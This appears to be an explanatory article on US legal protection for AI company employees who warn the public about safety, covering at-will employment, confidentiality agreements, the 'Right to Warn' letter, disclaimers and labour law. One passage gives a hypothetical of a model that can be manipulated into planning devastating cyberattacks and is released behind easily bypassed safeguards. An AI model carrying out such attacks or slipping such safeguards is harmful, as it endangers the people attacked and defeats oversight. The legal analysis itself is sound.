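# Legal protection of AI company employees who speak publicly about safety

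## What decides whether an AI company employee may speak in public?

Employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies sometimes want to warn the public that their employer's products, or the industry as a whole, are dangerous. In the United States, no single law determines whether they can do so and keep their jobs. The answer depends on the contracts they signed, their employer's workplace policies, labour law and various whistleblower statutes. Some employees add a personal-speech disclaimer to their posts, saying that the views are their own and not their employer's. They hope to separate the posts from the company's official position, meaning what the company says through people with authority to speak for it. Even if readers accept that separation, it may not protect the speaker from dismissal or a lawsuit.

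### Employment at will

Most American employees work "at will". In California, home to most of the large US AI developers, this means either side may end a job of no fixed length by giving notice to the other (*CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024, reproduced by Justia). Every state except Montana allows at-will employment, according to *Termination guidance for employers*, a US government web page from March 2025. Some reasons for dismissal are still illegal everywhere, including discrimination and retaliation for reporting unlawful or unsafe practices at work. People with a signed employment contract, a union agreement or a government job may fall outside the at-will rule. But US companies typically negotiate individual contracts only with senior staff, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), so an ordinary researcher is unlikely to have one.

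At-will employees have few arguments against dismissal, as the leading California case shows. John Guz had worked for the engineering company Bechtel for more than 20 years, with steady raises and good reviews, when it eliminated his unit and let him go. In *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), the California Supreme Court held that an at-will employer may dismiss an employee for any reason or none, and that the duty of good faith implied in every contract cannot change this. It also held that long and successful service does not by itself create a right to stay.

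Under the same judgment, *Guz*, written personnel policies can become terms of the employment contract, and a line in the handbook declaring everyone at will does not automatically cancel them. Some AI companies now promise in writing not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, warns in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that OpenAI's promise may be voluntary and not legally binding. A California employee could use *Guz* to make a reasonable argument that it is binding, but the argument would depend on the policy's wording and other evidence of what both sides understood, and the employee would probably be making it after losing the job.

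Courts also make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. In *Grinzi v. San Diego Hospice Corp.* (2004), the California Court of Appeal listed four situations that qualify: the employee was fired for refusing to break a statute, performing a statutory duty, exercising a constitutional or statutory right, or reporting a statutory violation for the public's benefit. The policy must rest on a constitution or a statute, so a judge cannot protect an employee's warning about a dangerous product just because the judge thinks such warnings are good. An employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law therefore needs a constitutional or statutory right to give the warning.

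### The First Amendment and private employers

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech against governments, not against private employers. It would stop California from fining a researcher for calling AI development reckless, but it would not stop a private company from firing the researcher for the same words.

The US Supreme Court restated in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that a private body counts as part of the government under the First Amendment only in a few circumstances, such as when it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed. Two producers had made a film critical of the private nonprofit that ran Manhattan's public access television channels, and the nonprofit later suspended them from its services. They sued under the First Amendment and lost by five votes to four. The majority held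 that heavy regulation, a government licence or a government contract does not by itself make a private body part of the government. An AI developer therefore does not owe its staff First Amendment rights merely because it sells to the military or must file safety reports with a state.

Joan Grinzi alleged that a private hospice dismissed her for belonging to an investment group in her own time. She argued, less directly, that even if the First Amendment did not bind the hospice, it expressed a public policy that the dismissal violated. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument. A federal appeals court had accepted a similar one under Pennsylvania law in 1983, but the California court found that decision unpersuasive and noted that other courts had criticised it. It also pointed out that Connecticut's legislature had passed a statute letting employees sue private employers over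 such dismissals, and that California's had not. A New Jersey appeal court has since taken the same view of private employers, as the law firm Cozen O'Connor reports in *#No Filter*.

Government employees have a limited First Amendment claim. Everyone else relies on what the employment law text at Open Casebook calls a "tattered patchwork" of common law and contract protections, supplemented by statutes. *Employee Rights and Free Speech*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, cites whistleblower laws and the National Labor Relations Act, a federal law that protects employees who act together over their work.

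### The documents an employee may be bound by

Four kinds of document do most of the work inside a company, and people often run them together.

A social media policy is a workplace rule that typically sets out who may speak for the company and how other employees should mark their posts as personal. The employer writes it, can usually change it, and enforces it through discipline.

A confidentiality agreement is a contract in which the employee promises not to reveal non-public information, whether or not it makes the company look bad. Employees usually sign one when they join, and it can still apply after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's exit agreement when he left in 2024. He risked losing equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, but he kept his freedom to criticise the company. He was still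 bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on his first day, as AIWI recounts.

Kokotajlo had turned down a non-disparagement term, a promise not to criticise the company even truthfully. Such a term can forbid statements that reveal nothing new. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold observe in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that OpenAI's 2024 exit terms would have barred criticism based on publicly known facts.

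An internal reporting policy describes how staff can raise a problem and what protection the company offers them. OpenAI has published its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) in full, which no other major AI company had done as of January 2026, according to AIWI. The policy covers contractors and interns as well as employees. They may report any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if they don't allege that a law was broken. They can go to a manager or the company's Compliance team, or use an anonymous "Integrity Line". Compliance then consults specialists and may pass the matter up to senior leadership or a committee of the board. This review is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it may find that they already are. OpenAI says it is not a formal investigation.

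The policy also lets staff go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. Its main text gives them no similar freedom to go to the press or the public, and it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. Only an appendix for the European Union discusses when the law may protect public disclosure.

### What, to whom, and by whom

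Legal protection depends first on what the employee says. Different rules apply to opinions about the industry, criticism of the employer and disclosure of non-public information, even when all three express the same worry. The employer and employee may disagree about which of these is at issue. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said they violated policies on handling sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to speaking out, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Balesni said they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interest.

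The law also distinguishes between telling a manager, telling an authority such as a regulator or attorney general, and telling the public, even if the words are identical. Whistleblower statutes often specify which recipients are covered. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress that Bullock and Arnold support, would protect warnings of serious danger made inside the company or to government officials, but not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

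Protection also depends on the speaker's position. The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so a team lead may have less protection than the people on the team. SB 53, California's September 2025 AI safety law, limits its main whistleblower protections to staff who assess or manage the most serious risks. A contractor may also have two sets of rules to follow. OpenAI, for instance, asks its contract workers to take some concerns to their own employer first. Former employees cannot be fired, but they can still be sued over confidential information, and some hold equity that gives the company leverage.

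### The "Right to Warn" letter

The gaps in these rules became a public issue on 4 June 2024, when eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, was the only current employee among them. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

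The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers and limits of their systems that outsiders do not, but have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower protection inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

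They asked companies for four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism in which staff may raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
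4. Not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth demand went furthest. The signatories said employees should stay free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed, but accepted that employees should use that process first once it did.

Bullock and Arnold later illustrated the argument about legality with a hypothetical. A company's routine evaluation finds that, with a little manipulation, its new model will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under competitive pressure, the company releases the model behind safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal, and doubted that an employee fired for reporting it confidentially to a government agency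 would have had any legal remedy. They were writing before SB 53 became law, but the example still shows why making protection depend on illegality works poorly when a technology develops faster than its regulation.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same day as the letter, complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, but the confidentiality obligations the signatories were protesting also limited the details they could give. Ziegler, one of the organisers, told the Associated Press in a story Newsday carried that he was less interested in scolding OpenAI than in getting every frontier company to increase oversight and transparency. OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and its spokesperson pointed to the Integrity Line, which had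 opened that April.

The letter was not binding, but OpenAI's 2026 policy partly meets its second demand, since the Integrity Line is anonymous and staff may approach regulators directly. However, reports to the line go to the company's own Compliance team rather than an independent organisation, and the policy does not give staff the freedom to speak publicly that the third and fourth demands called for.

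### What the employer can fairly protect

Even the signatories accepted that companies have secrets worth keeping. A competitor could profit from training methods or model designs, and Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger whistleblower laws, warn that too broad a law might let a disgruntled employee hand over technical secrets with impunity. OpenAI (2026), announcing its revised reporting policy, distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It justified its ban on revealing trade secrets partly by the technology's importance to US national security, while preserving the right to make legally protected disclosures. Disclosing an unpublished safety test can both raise a concern and reveal a secret, because the result that shows the danger may also show an attacker what the model can do.

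Companies also want to control who speaks for them. Here they worry less about leaks than about the public mistaking an employee's views for the company's. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says that people at the company who take part in politics in a personal capacity speak for themselves. It applies this to OpenAI's own president, Greg Brockman, who has supported the political group Leading the Future. OpenAI concedes that such activity can raise questions about what the company believes. A junior researcher's post raises the same kind of concern, though it is less likely than a president's donation to mislead anyone about company policy.

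### Three posts

A hypothetical researcher works in California for a large frontier developer, a company that trains AI models above the computing threshold in SB 53. The researcher evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, manages nobody, works at will and signed a confidentiality agreement on joining. The researcher is thinking of publishing three posts from a personal social media account, each with a disclaimer that the views are not the employer's.

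Post A says that companies are developing AI too fast. This is an opinion about the industry and reveals nothing about the employer. Almost two-thirds of Americans agreed with it in an Associated Press-NORC poll that CBS News reported in October 2026.

Post B directly criticises the employer over its latest launch, but uses only facts that are already public, from sources such as the company's own safety report and press coverage.

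Post C reveals an unpublished test result suggesting that one of the employer's models poses a catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses that term for the risk of certain kinds of AI incident that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical took a comparable result to a government agency in confidence. An employee who published post C would give the result to everyone, including competitors and anyone who might want to misuse the model.

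## Does "these are my own views" separate a warning from the company's official position?

### What companies ask of staff who post

Employees who write "these are my own views" on a post are often following their employer's instructions. IBM issued an early set in 2005, which *Guidelines for IBM Bloggers* (Jerz, 2005) summarizes. IBM told employees who blogged about the company to give their name and, when relevant, their role, write in the first person, and make clear that they did not speak for IBM. It also offered a model disclaimer stating that the postings were "my own and don't necessarily represent IBM's positions, strategies or opinions". A separate rule told bloggers not to include confidential information.

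Datamation quoted James Snell, who worked on software standards at IBM, on the reasons for the rules. He said many employees were already blogging, and IBM wanted to formalise its support and help them avoid ending up like "certain notable ex-employees of certain other notable companies". IBM therefore presented the disclaimer as part of blogging without losing one's job, but it did not promise in its summary that employees who followed the rules would keep their jobs.

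Google, which owns the AI developer Google DeepMind, publishes its code of conduct, last updated in January 2024. Staff must not disclose confidential proprietary information, and unless Google has authorised them, they must not represent "(or otherwise give the impression)" that they are speaking for it. Both rules cover social media and contact with the press. A disclaimer helps an employee avoid giving that impression, but it doesn't allow them to disclose confidential information. Google also tells staff that they should generally consult two further communications policies before saying anything externally, so a researcher who has read only the public code doesn't know everything the company expects.

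In its June 2026 statement on political advocacy, OpenAI asked people to judge its policy views by what it says and does publicly, and promised to argue for them "in our own name". By that standard, an employee's post is not part of the company's official position, even if the employee is well informed and the company agrees.

In a typical policy, the company therefore asks employees to name their employer where relevant, say that they speak for themselves and leave official statements to designated people. Labour law may limit how far a US employer can insist on the disclaimer, but authors usually lose little by including one. The first two instructions are in tension, though, because readers learn from the employer's name why the author is worth listening to, and are then told not to connect the author's views with the employer.

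### Professors and civil servants

The *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, an agreement between the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges, contains an early version of this rule for universities. Under the statement, professors who speak or write as citizens should be free from institutional censorship or discipline. In return, they should be accurate and restrained, respect other people's opinions, and "make every effort to indicate that they are not speaking for the institution". The two associations reasoned that the public may judge a university by what its professors say.

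Straight after endorsing the statement, they also adopted an interpretation that let a college bring charges if a professor ignored this advice and the college believed that the professor's public remarks raised grave doubts about their fitness for the job. In 1964 an AAUP committee said that an opinion expressed as a citizen cannot justify dismissal unless it clearly demonstrates unfitness to serve. The committee added that such remarks rarely bear on fitness, and that the professor's whole record should count. A professor accused of unfitness should also receive written charges and a hearing, with an adviser of their choice. Under these standards, forgetting a disclaimer would hardly be enough to justify dismissal.

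US federal employees have a stricter rule about titles. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Teaching, speaking, and writing* generally bars them from using their official title to identify themselves when they teach, speak or write outside their government jobs. They may include the title among several biographical details if it is no more prominent than the others. They may also use it in a scientific or professional journal with a "reasonably prominent disclaimer" that satisfies their agency. In an example from NIH, the government's medical research agency, a scientist who writes a journal article with an outside colleague may use the title if the article includes a prominent note that the work was done in a personal capacity and that the views may not be those of NIH or the government.

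The Defense Department's supplementary rule, which FindLaw reproduces, goes further. Employees who mention their title as a biographical detail must add a disclaimer if a significant part of their subject is their own agency's policies, programmes or operations, unless the agency has authorised them to present its position. These are the subjects on which readers are most likely to take the author for an official source. A department engineer could write about gardening without a disclaimer.

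Even with a disclaimer, federal employees may not accept outside payment for speaking or writing that relates to their official duties, including anything that draws substantially on non-public information. An NIH cancer scientist, for example, may earn money from a general textbook on cancer treatment but not from a book about their own NIH research.

Professors accept a duty to make clear that they don't speak for their university, and in return the university accepts limits on its power to punish them. An at-will researcher at an AI company usually takes on the same duty without the same protection. Federal employees fall in between because they have a limited First Amendment claim against their employer.

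### Can a post commit the company?

Agency law determines when one person, the agent, can create legal obligations for another, the principal. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarizes this law in its *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which American courts often consult. The *Restatement* distinguishes two kinds of authority.

An agent has actual authority to take an action if they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to take it. A communications director whose company has told them to announce a refund has actual authority to announce it, but a researcher whose company has told staff to leave announcements to the communications team does not. A disclaimer confirms that the researcher claims no authority, but they would lack it even without the disclaimer because of the company's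 instructions.

According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024), a speaker has apparent authority only if an outsider reasonably believes the speaker has authority to act for the company and can trace that belief to something the company itself said or did. The speaker's own claims are not enough. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". The outsider must also have relied on the company's words or conduct, been harmed as a result and had a reasonable justification for relying on them.

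Suppose a junior researcher posts that their company will delay its next model by a year, and a customer cancels a project as a result. If the company has never presented the researcher as someone who can announce release dates, the customer has a weak claim against the company, whether or not the post carried a disclaimer.

Suppose the company has introduced its head of safety at press events as the person to ask about release decisions, and the head of safety posts the same news from a personal account. The customer can cite those introductions as evidence that the head of safety spoke for the company. A disclaimer would help the company by making it harder for the customer to argue that they reasonably took the post as an announcement. A disclaimer therefore matters more legally for senior people than for junior ones, but it may also be less convincing, because the company has spent months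 presenting this person as its spokesperson.

Most safety warnings don't commit the employer to anything. Someone who writes that AI companies are moving too fast has not promised anything on their employer's behalf, and nobody is likely to sue the employer to enforce the statement. But lacking authority to speak for the company doesn't protect an employee from discipline. The company could cite that lack of authority as a reason, arguing that the researcher spoke about something they had been told to leave to others.

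### When staff must name their employer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is concerned about employees who seem too separate from their company. Its Endorsement Guides explain how it applies the law against deceptive advertising to people who recommend products. They should clearly disclose any connection to the seller, such as a job, that readers would not expect and that could affect how much weight readers give the recommendation. The FTC gives the example of someone who works for a maker of music players and praises its product on an enthusiast forum without mentioning the job.

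The forum's readers need to know that the author works for the manufacturer. "These are my own views" does not make that clear, and it could make things worse by suggesting that the author is an independent customer.

An AI researcher who recommends their employer's new model should therefore say where they work. The guides have little relevance to a researcher who only warns people about that model, because the warning doesn't promote it. But if a researcher calls a competitor's model dangerous and recommends their own company's as a safer choice, the post starts to look like advertising, and the researcher should disclose their job even if the safety concern is sincere.

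An employee can state their job and say that the views are their own in one sentence, such as "I test models at this company, and these are my own views." This is more informative than the disclaimer alone, and it gives readers a reason to think the employee has inside knowledge.

### The post as evidence against the company

A personal post can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit against the employer. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. But under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2)(D), an employee's statement "on a matter within the scope of that relationship and while it existed" is not hearsay when a party suing the company offers it against the company.

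A judge applying the rule would ask whether the author worked for the company when they made the statement, and whether the statement concerned something within their job. The judge would not need to find that the company had authorised it. A neighbouring provision, Rule 801(d)(2)(C), already covers authorised statements. The drafting committee wanted to cover more than these, because few employers hire people to make damaging statements and the traditional test, which depended on authority, usually excluded such statements.

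*Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978) is a well-known example. Kenneth Poos, who worked for a wildlife centre, kept one of its wolves at home. After a small child was hurt in the wolf's enclosure, Poos left a note for the centre's president saying that the wolf had bitten a child. A federal appeals court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider the note as evidence against the centre, even though Poos had not seen what happened.

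A disclaimer is therefore unlikely to stop a post from being used as evidence in court. If a model evaluator writes that their employer tested its latest system inadequately, the post is about the evaluator's own work, and the rule does not depend on whether the company approved it. The company could still argue that the evaluator had no part in the relevant tests or that the post is too vague to prove anything. Jurors would probably still see the post, though they might give a personal opinion less weight than an official report.

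Whether a warning could count against the company depends on the employee's job and on whether they still work there when they post it. The rule probably would not apply if an accountant at the same company published identical words, because testing models is not part of an accountant's work. It would not apply to the evaluator either if they posted the warning after leaving, even a week later.

This gives employers a practical reason to care about posts that nobody would mistake for official statements. It doesn't show that punishing the author is justified or lawful.

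### Senior staff and people who write about their own work

A disclaimer does least to separate a warning from the company's position when the author's job is what makes the warning newsworthy. FEDweek lists signs that a US government employee's social media post may look official, including using the government connection to support the statement and being authorised to speak for the government as part of the job. The guidance it describes recommends a clear and conspicuous disclaimer in doubtful cases. By the same standards, a safety lead at an AI company has a problem whenever they write about safety, because readers who know about their job will treat it as support for what they say, even if the post doesn't mention it.

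In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon was relatively junior, but according to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*, the posts gained attention after a more senior employee, Evan Hubinger, said Coxon was right.

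Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads its research on supervising highly capable systems, also said that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Marks was speaking in a personal capacity and gave his job title in the same sentence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, treated the support of current staff as what set this resignation apart from earlier ones. The two leads could say they spoke for themselves, but reporters were interested in them because of their jobs at Anthropic.

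Hubinger's wording made it harder to separate the warning from Anthropic's official position. The "we" in "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" could refer to AI researchers in general, to people at Anthropic or to Anthropic itself. Hubinger soon posted a clarification that Anthropic had acknowledged the concern in its risk report but considered present systems unlikely to gain that kind of power. Writing "I" would probably make it clearer that an author is speaking as an individual.

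An Anthropic spokesperson gave the company's official position, describing its safeguards as among the strongest in the industry. The spokesperson also said that AI would bring "unprecedented risks" and that the company favoured a lawful way for the industry to pace its releases. The company and its worried employees clearly agreed on some points, but they were further apart on whether Anthropic was ready. KSL reported Hubinger as saying that the company had good intentions but no plan to avoid superintelligence beyond human control. A disclaimer is most useful for a claim like that, which the company has not made and may not accept.

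Executives have an even harder time separating their own views from the company's position. When OpenAI described Greg Brockman's support for Leading the Future as personal, it found it necessary to add that it did not direct the group's activities or have visibility into its operations, and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

### An open letter and a court brief

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI responded publicly in different ways, including with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided".

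Nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees had signed the open letter early on (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*). The total later approached a thousand (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The signatories urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same uses (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). They believed the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, and wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (The News International, *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*).

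This letter would be hard to mistake for either company's official position because the signatories were asking their leaders to adopt one, so the request itself served as a disclaimer. According to The Decoder, more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for similar limits. A letter to a senior colleague is even less likely to confuse the public, at least until someone reports on it.

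The government then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. A group of Google and OpenAI employees supported it with an amicus brief, in which people outside a case offer the court their arguments. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signatories, including Dean. The brief identified them as "engineers, researchers, scientists, and other professionals" at the two companies. Fortune (2026) reported that they had all signed in a personal capacity, as did Irpan (2026), one of the signatories, in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*.

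Microsoft (2026) filed a corporate brief in the same case, supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order. As Irpan pointed out, that brief did speak for the company. A judge could easily tell this employer's brief from the one filed by a group of individuals.

Signing in a personal capacity still carried risk. Irpan considered the possible effects on their career and signed, not expecting much harm. Fortune reported that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, which put the OpenAI signatories in the awkward position of siding with a competitor against one of their employer's customers. The words "personal capacity" could make clear that OpenAI had not joined the case, but they could not stop a manager from resenting the signature.

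### Do readers pay attention?

Gizmodo reported in its headline that Google and OpenAI had filed the brief, but the article correctly described the signatories as people who worked there. Anyone who saw only the headline would have wrongly concluded that two large companies had gone to court to support a competitor.

That single headline can't show how often readers make this mistake. Employers assume in their policies that disclaimers work, and neither the AAUP's statement nor the federal ethics rule cites an experiment showing that they do. A good test would randomly assign readers to see the same warning with or without a disclaimer, and vary the author's job from junior engineer to head of safety. Researchers would ask readers what they thought the company believed, then ask again a week later, since people may remember a claim and forget who made it. They should also measure whether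 the disclaimer makes the warning less persuasive, which could be a serious drawback for an employee trying to alert the public.

The disclaimer's placement probably matters. A line in a social media profile won't appear in a screenshot of a single post, and a journalist quoting one sentence may leave out the next. NIH advises placing the disclaimer where readers will see it, which makes sense for AI researchers as well. For an important warning, that means including the disclaimer in the post and repeating it to any reporter who calls.

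### What the disclaimer does for posts A, B and C

A disclaimer identifies who is speaking, but it doesn't permit the author to reveal secrets or remove the employer's power to discipline them. For example, Benjamin De Kraker reported in 2025 that xAI had threatened to dismiss him over a personal post ranking AI models. The disclaimer would help the hypothetical researcher, a model evaluator, to a different degree in each of the three posts.

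The disclaimer suits post A, the opinion that companies are developing AI too fast. The researcher manages nobody and isn't a spokesperson, so readers have little reason to treat the post as a company announcement. The FTC's guides are not a concern because the post promotes nothing. A lawyer suing the company would also struggle to use the post against it, since the speed of the whole industry has little to do with one evaluator's duties. But unless a statute or contract protects the post, the employer could still fire the researcher for expressing that opinion, even if the researcher followed the social media policy.

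Post B criticises the employer's latest launch using public facts. Few readers would think the company had officially attacked its own product, so the disclaimer mostly confirms what they would have assumed. They are more likely to suspect, wrongly, that the researcher, who tests models for a living, has seen something worse inside the company. The researcher can reduce that risk by linking to the safety report or news story behind each claim and stating that the post relies on nothing else. This would also help if the company later alleged a leak. The post could still become evidence against the employer if it deals with the researcher's own area of work. If the company wants to punish the researcher, it will probably call the post disloyal or harmful to the business rather than complain about confusion over who was speaking.

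The disclaimer is almost useless for post C, the unpublished test result, because a test result is not a view. The researcher can say that their interpretation of the result isn't the company's, but the result still came from confidential work that they promised to keep private. Google treats confidentiality and speaking for the company as separate matters, and OpenAI's ban on unauthorised disclosure applies whether or not the author claims to speak for the company. Post C is also the most likely to be useful in a lawsuit against the employer, because it describes the researcher's own field of work in specific terms.

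The researcher would do better to think about who receives the result. OpenAI tells its staff that they may report potentially catastrophic safety issues to the California Attorney General's hotline, and someone who does so doesn't need to add that the views are their own.

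## Which US laws protect public speech itself?

Most whistleblower laws protect reports to a manager or an authority. A few American laws can also protect statements to a newspaper or in a public post. The main one is the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935, which most people associate with unions. Some states also forbid employers to punish employees for political activity. Legislators did not write these laws to cover warnings about dangerous products, so an employee's public warning about AI has to qualify as something else the laws protect, such as labor or political activity.

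### Who can use Section 7

Section 7 of the NLRA gives employees the right to form unions, bargain collectively and engage in other "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". An employer breaks the law by firing or disciplining people for using that right. Employees who think their employer has done this can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). The agency's general counsel decides whether to prosecute. The Board's members decide the case and can order the employer to reinstate the employee with back pay, although a federal appeals court may review the order.

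Employees don't need a union to use Section 7. It covers two or more people who act together over their terms and conditions of employment, according to the NLRB's *Employee Rights*. Roberts (2026) notes in *Employer's Dress Code Ban on BLM Apparel During Work Hours Upheld* that nearly all non-union employers must comply with the Act. The Board found that Vermont Information Processing, a software company, broke the law by firing four employees over activity that included a spreadsheet for sharing their salaries. A federal appeals court enforced part of the Board's order in May 2026, according to an NLRB case summary (2026).

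The Act defines the supervisors it excludes by their powers rather than their job titles, and they include people who use independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the US Supreme Court also excluded managers who formulate and carry out the employer's policies. A senior researcher who only does research probably still counts as an employee, but one who runs a team or helps set the company's rules for releasing models may not. Research leads like the two who backed Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic are the most likely to fall outside the Act.

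### Acting with colleagues

Activity is generally "concerted" if an employee acts with other employees or on their authority, and not only for himself or herself. One person can meet this test by raising a group complaint.

In 2003, school bus drivers in Belchertown, Massachusetts, feared that a low bidder for the school district's contract, Five Star Transportation, would cut their pay and benefits. Their union held a meeting and gave them a sample letter, and the drivers wrote to the district individually. Five Star won the contract and refused to consider hiring eleven of them because of their letters. The National Labor Relations Board ruled for six of the drivers in 2007. In *Transportation Div., et al v. NLRB* (2008), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England, agreed that these six had acted in concert, because their letters raised concerns the group had discussed and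 Five Star had enough information to realise that it was facing a group.

An AI researcher who posts without consulting anyone would struggle to meet this test, even if many colleagues privately agree. A disclaimer such as "these are my own views" could slightly weaken the researcher's case. It is meant to distance the post from the company, but the company's lawyers could quote it as evidence that the researcher was not acting with or for colleagues. The phrase should not decide a case, because the Board looks at what actually happened. If several people are behind a post, "we are speaking for ourselves and not for the company" would be a better disclaimer.

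The National Labor Relations Board may soon narrow what it counts as protected activity. Recent decisions extended protection to more individual complaints and to some advocacy for people who are not employees, and Fisher Phillips' *What Employers Should Expect from the NLRB in 2026* (2026) predicts that the Board will revisit them. By custom, the Board overturns precedents only with three votes. A new member joined its two Republicans in August 2026, according to Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026). HR Law Watch's *NLRB Composition Shifts With Macy's Arrival* (2026) says the timing and scope of any changes will depend on which cases reach the Board.

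### Taking a complaint outside the company

The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978) that employees may look for help beyond their employer. The case began when workers at a Texas paper manufacturer wanted to hand out a union newsletter at the plant. The newsletter urged readers to write to legislators against adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which restricted union membership requirements, to the Texas constitution. It also criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and told readers to register to vote. Eastex, which already paid more than the proposed minimum, objected that these subjects were political and unrelated to any dispute it could settle.

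The Court ruled against Eastex by seven votes to two. It held that employees may try to "improve their lot as employees" by appealing to legislators, agencies and courts, and accepted that a higher minimum wage tends to affect wages well above it. But it assumed that some activities would have too "attenuated" a connection to employees' interests as employees, and left the Board to decide which ones. It declined to exclude everything political from protection, because some people can see almost any issue as political.

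AI employees who campaigned together for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have a good argument under *Eastex*, since the bill would improve their own legal position at work. Their argument would be weaker for a bill that required companies to test their models, because it would mainly benefit the public. A union fired an employee who was also a Maryland state delegate after the employee testified for police reform. In 2020 an NLRB attorney advised that federal labour law did not protect the employee, whose testimony had nothing to do with the job, according to Law360's *Non-Work Political Advocacy Not Shielded By Labor Law* (2020).

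Employees can also go to the press. The NLRB's *Cincinnati. Ohio* describes a school bus driver who told a television reporter that students kicked, pushed and spat at drivers, and that management had not responded to complaints. The company fired her after the interview aired, and the NLRB concluded that the firing was illegal. In 2021 the First Circuit upheld protection for a Maine hospital employee who wrote to a newspaper about disputes between staff and management.

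In cases like these, the Board asks whether the employees made clear that they were in a dispute with an employer, and whether they said anything "so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue" that they lost protection. "Dispute" has a broad meaning. The First Circuit accepted that the Belchertown drivers had a dispute with Five Star before it was their employer. But someone who only tells the public that a product is dangerous has not shown a disagreement about work.

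### When criticism is disloyal

In the leading case on disloyalty, *National Labor Relations Board v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard*, the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a television station. During a labour dispute with the station, they had distributed 5,000 handbills that condemned the quality of its programmes but did not mention working conditions or ask the public to support the technicians. The Court called the handbills "a sharp, public, disparaging attack" on the company's product, according to FindLaw's text of the decision.

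Judges still disagree about whether the technicians lost protection because they attacked the product or because they failed to connect the attack to their dispute. The answer affects whether employees who carefully explain that connection are protected.

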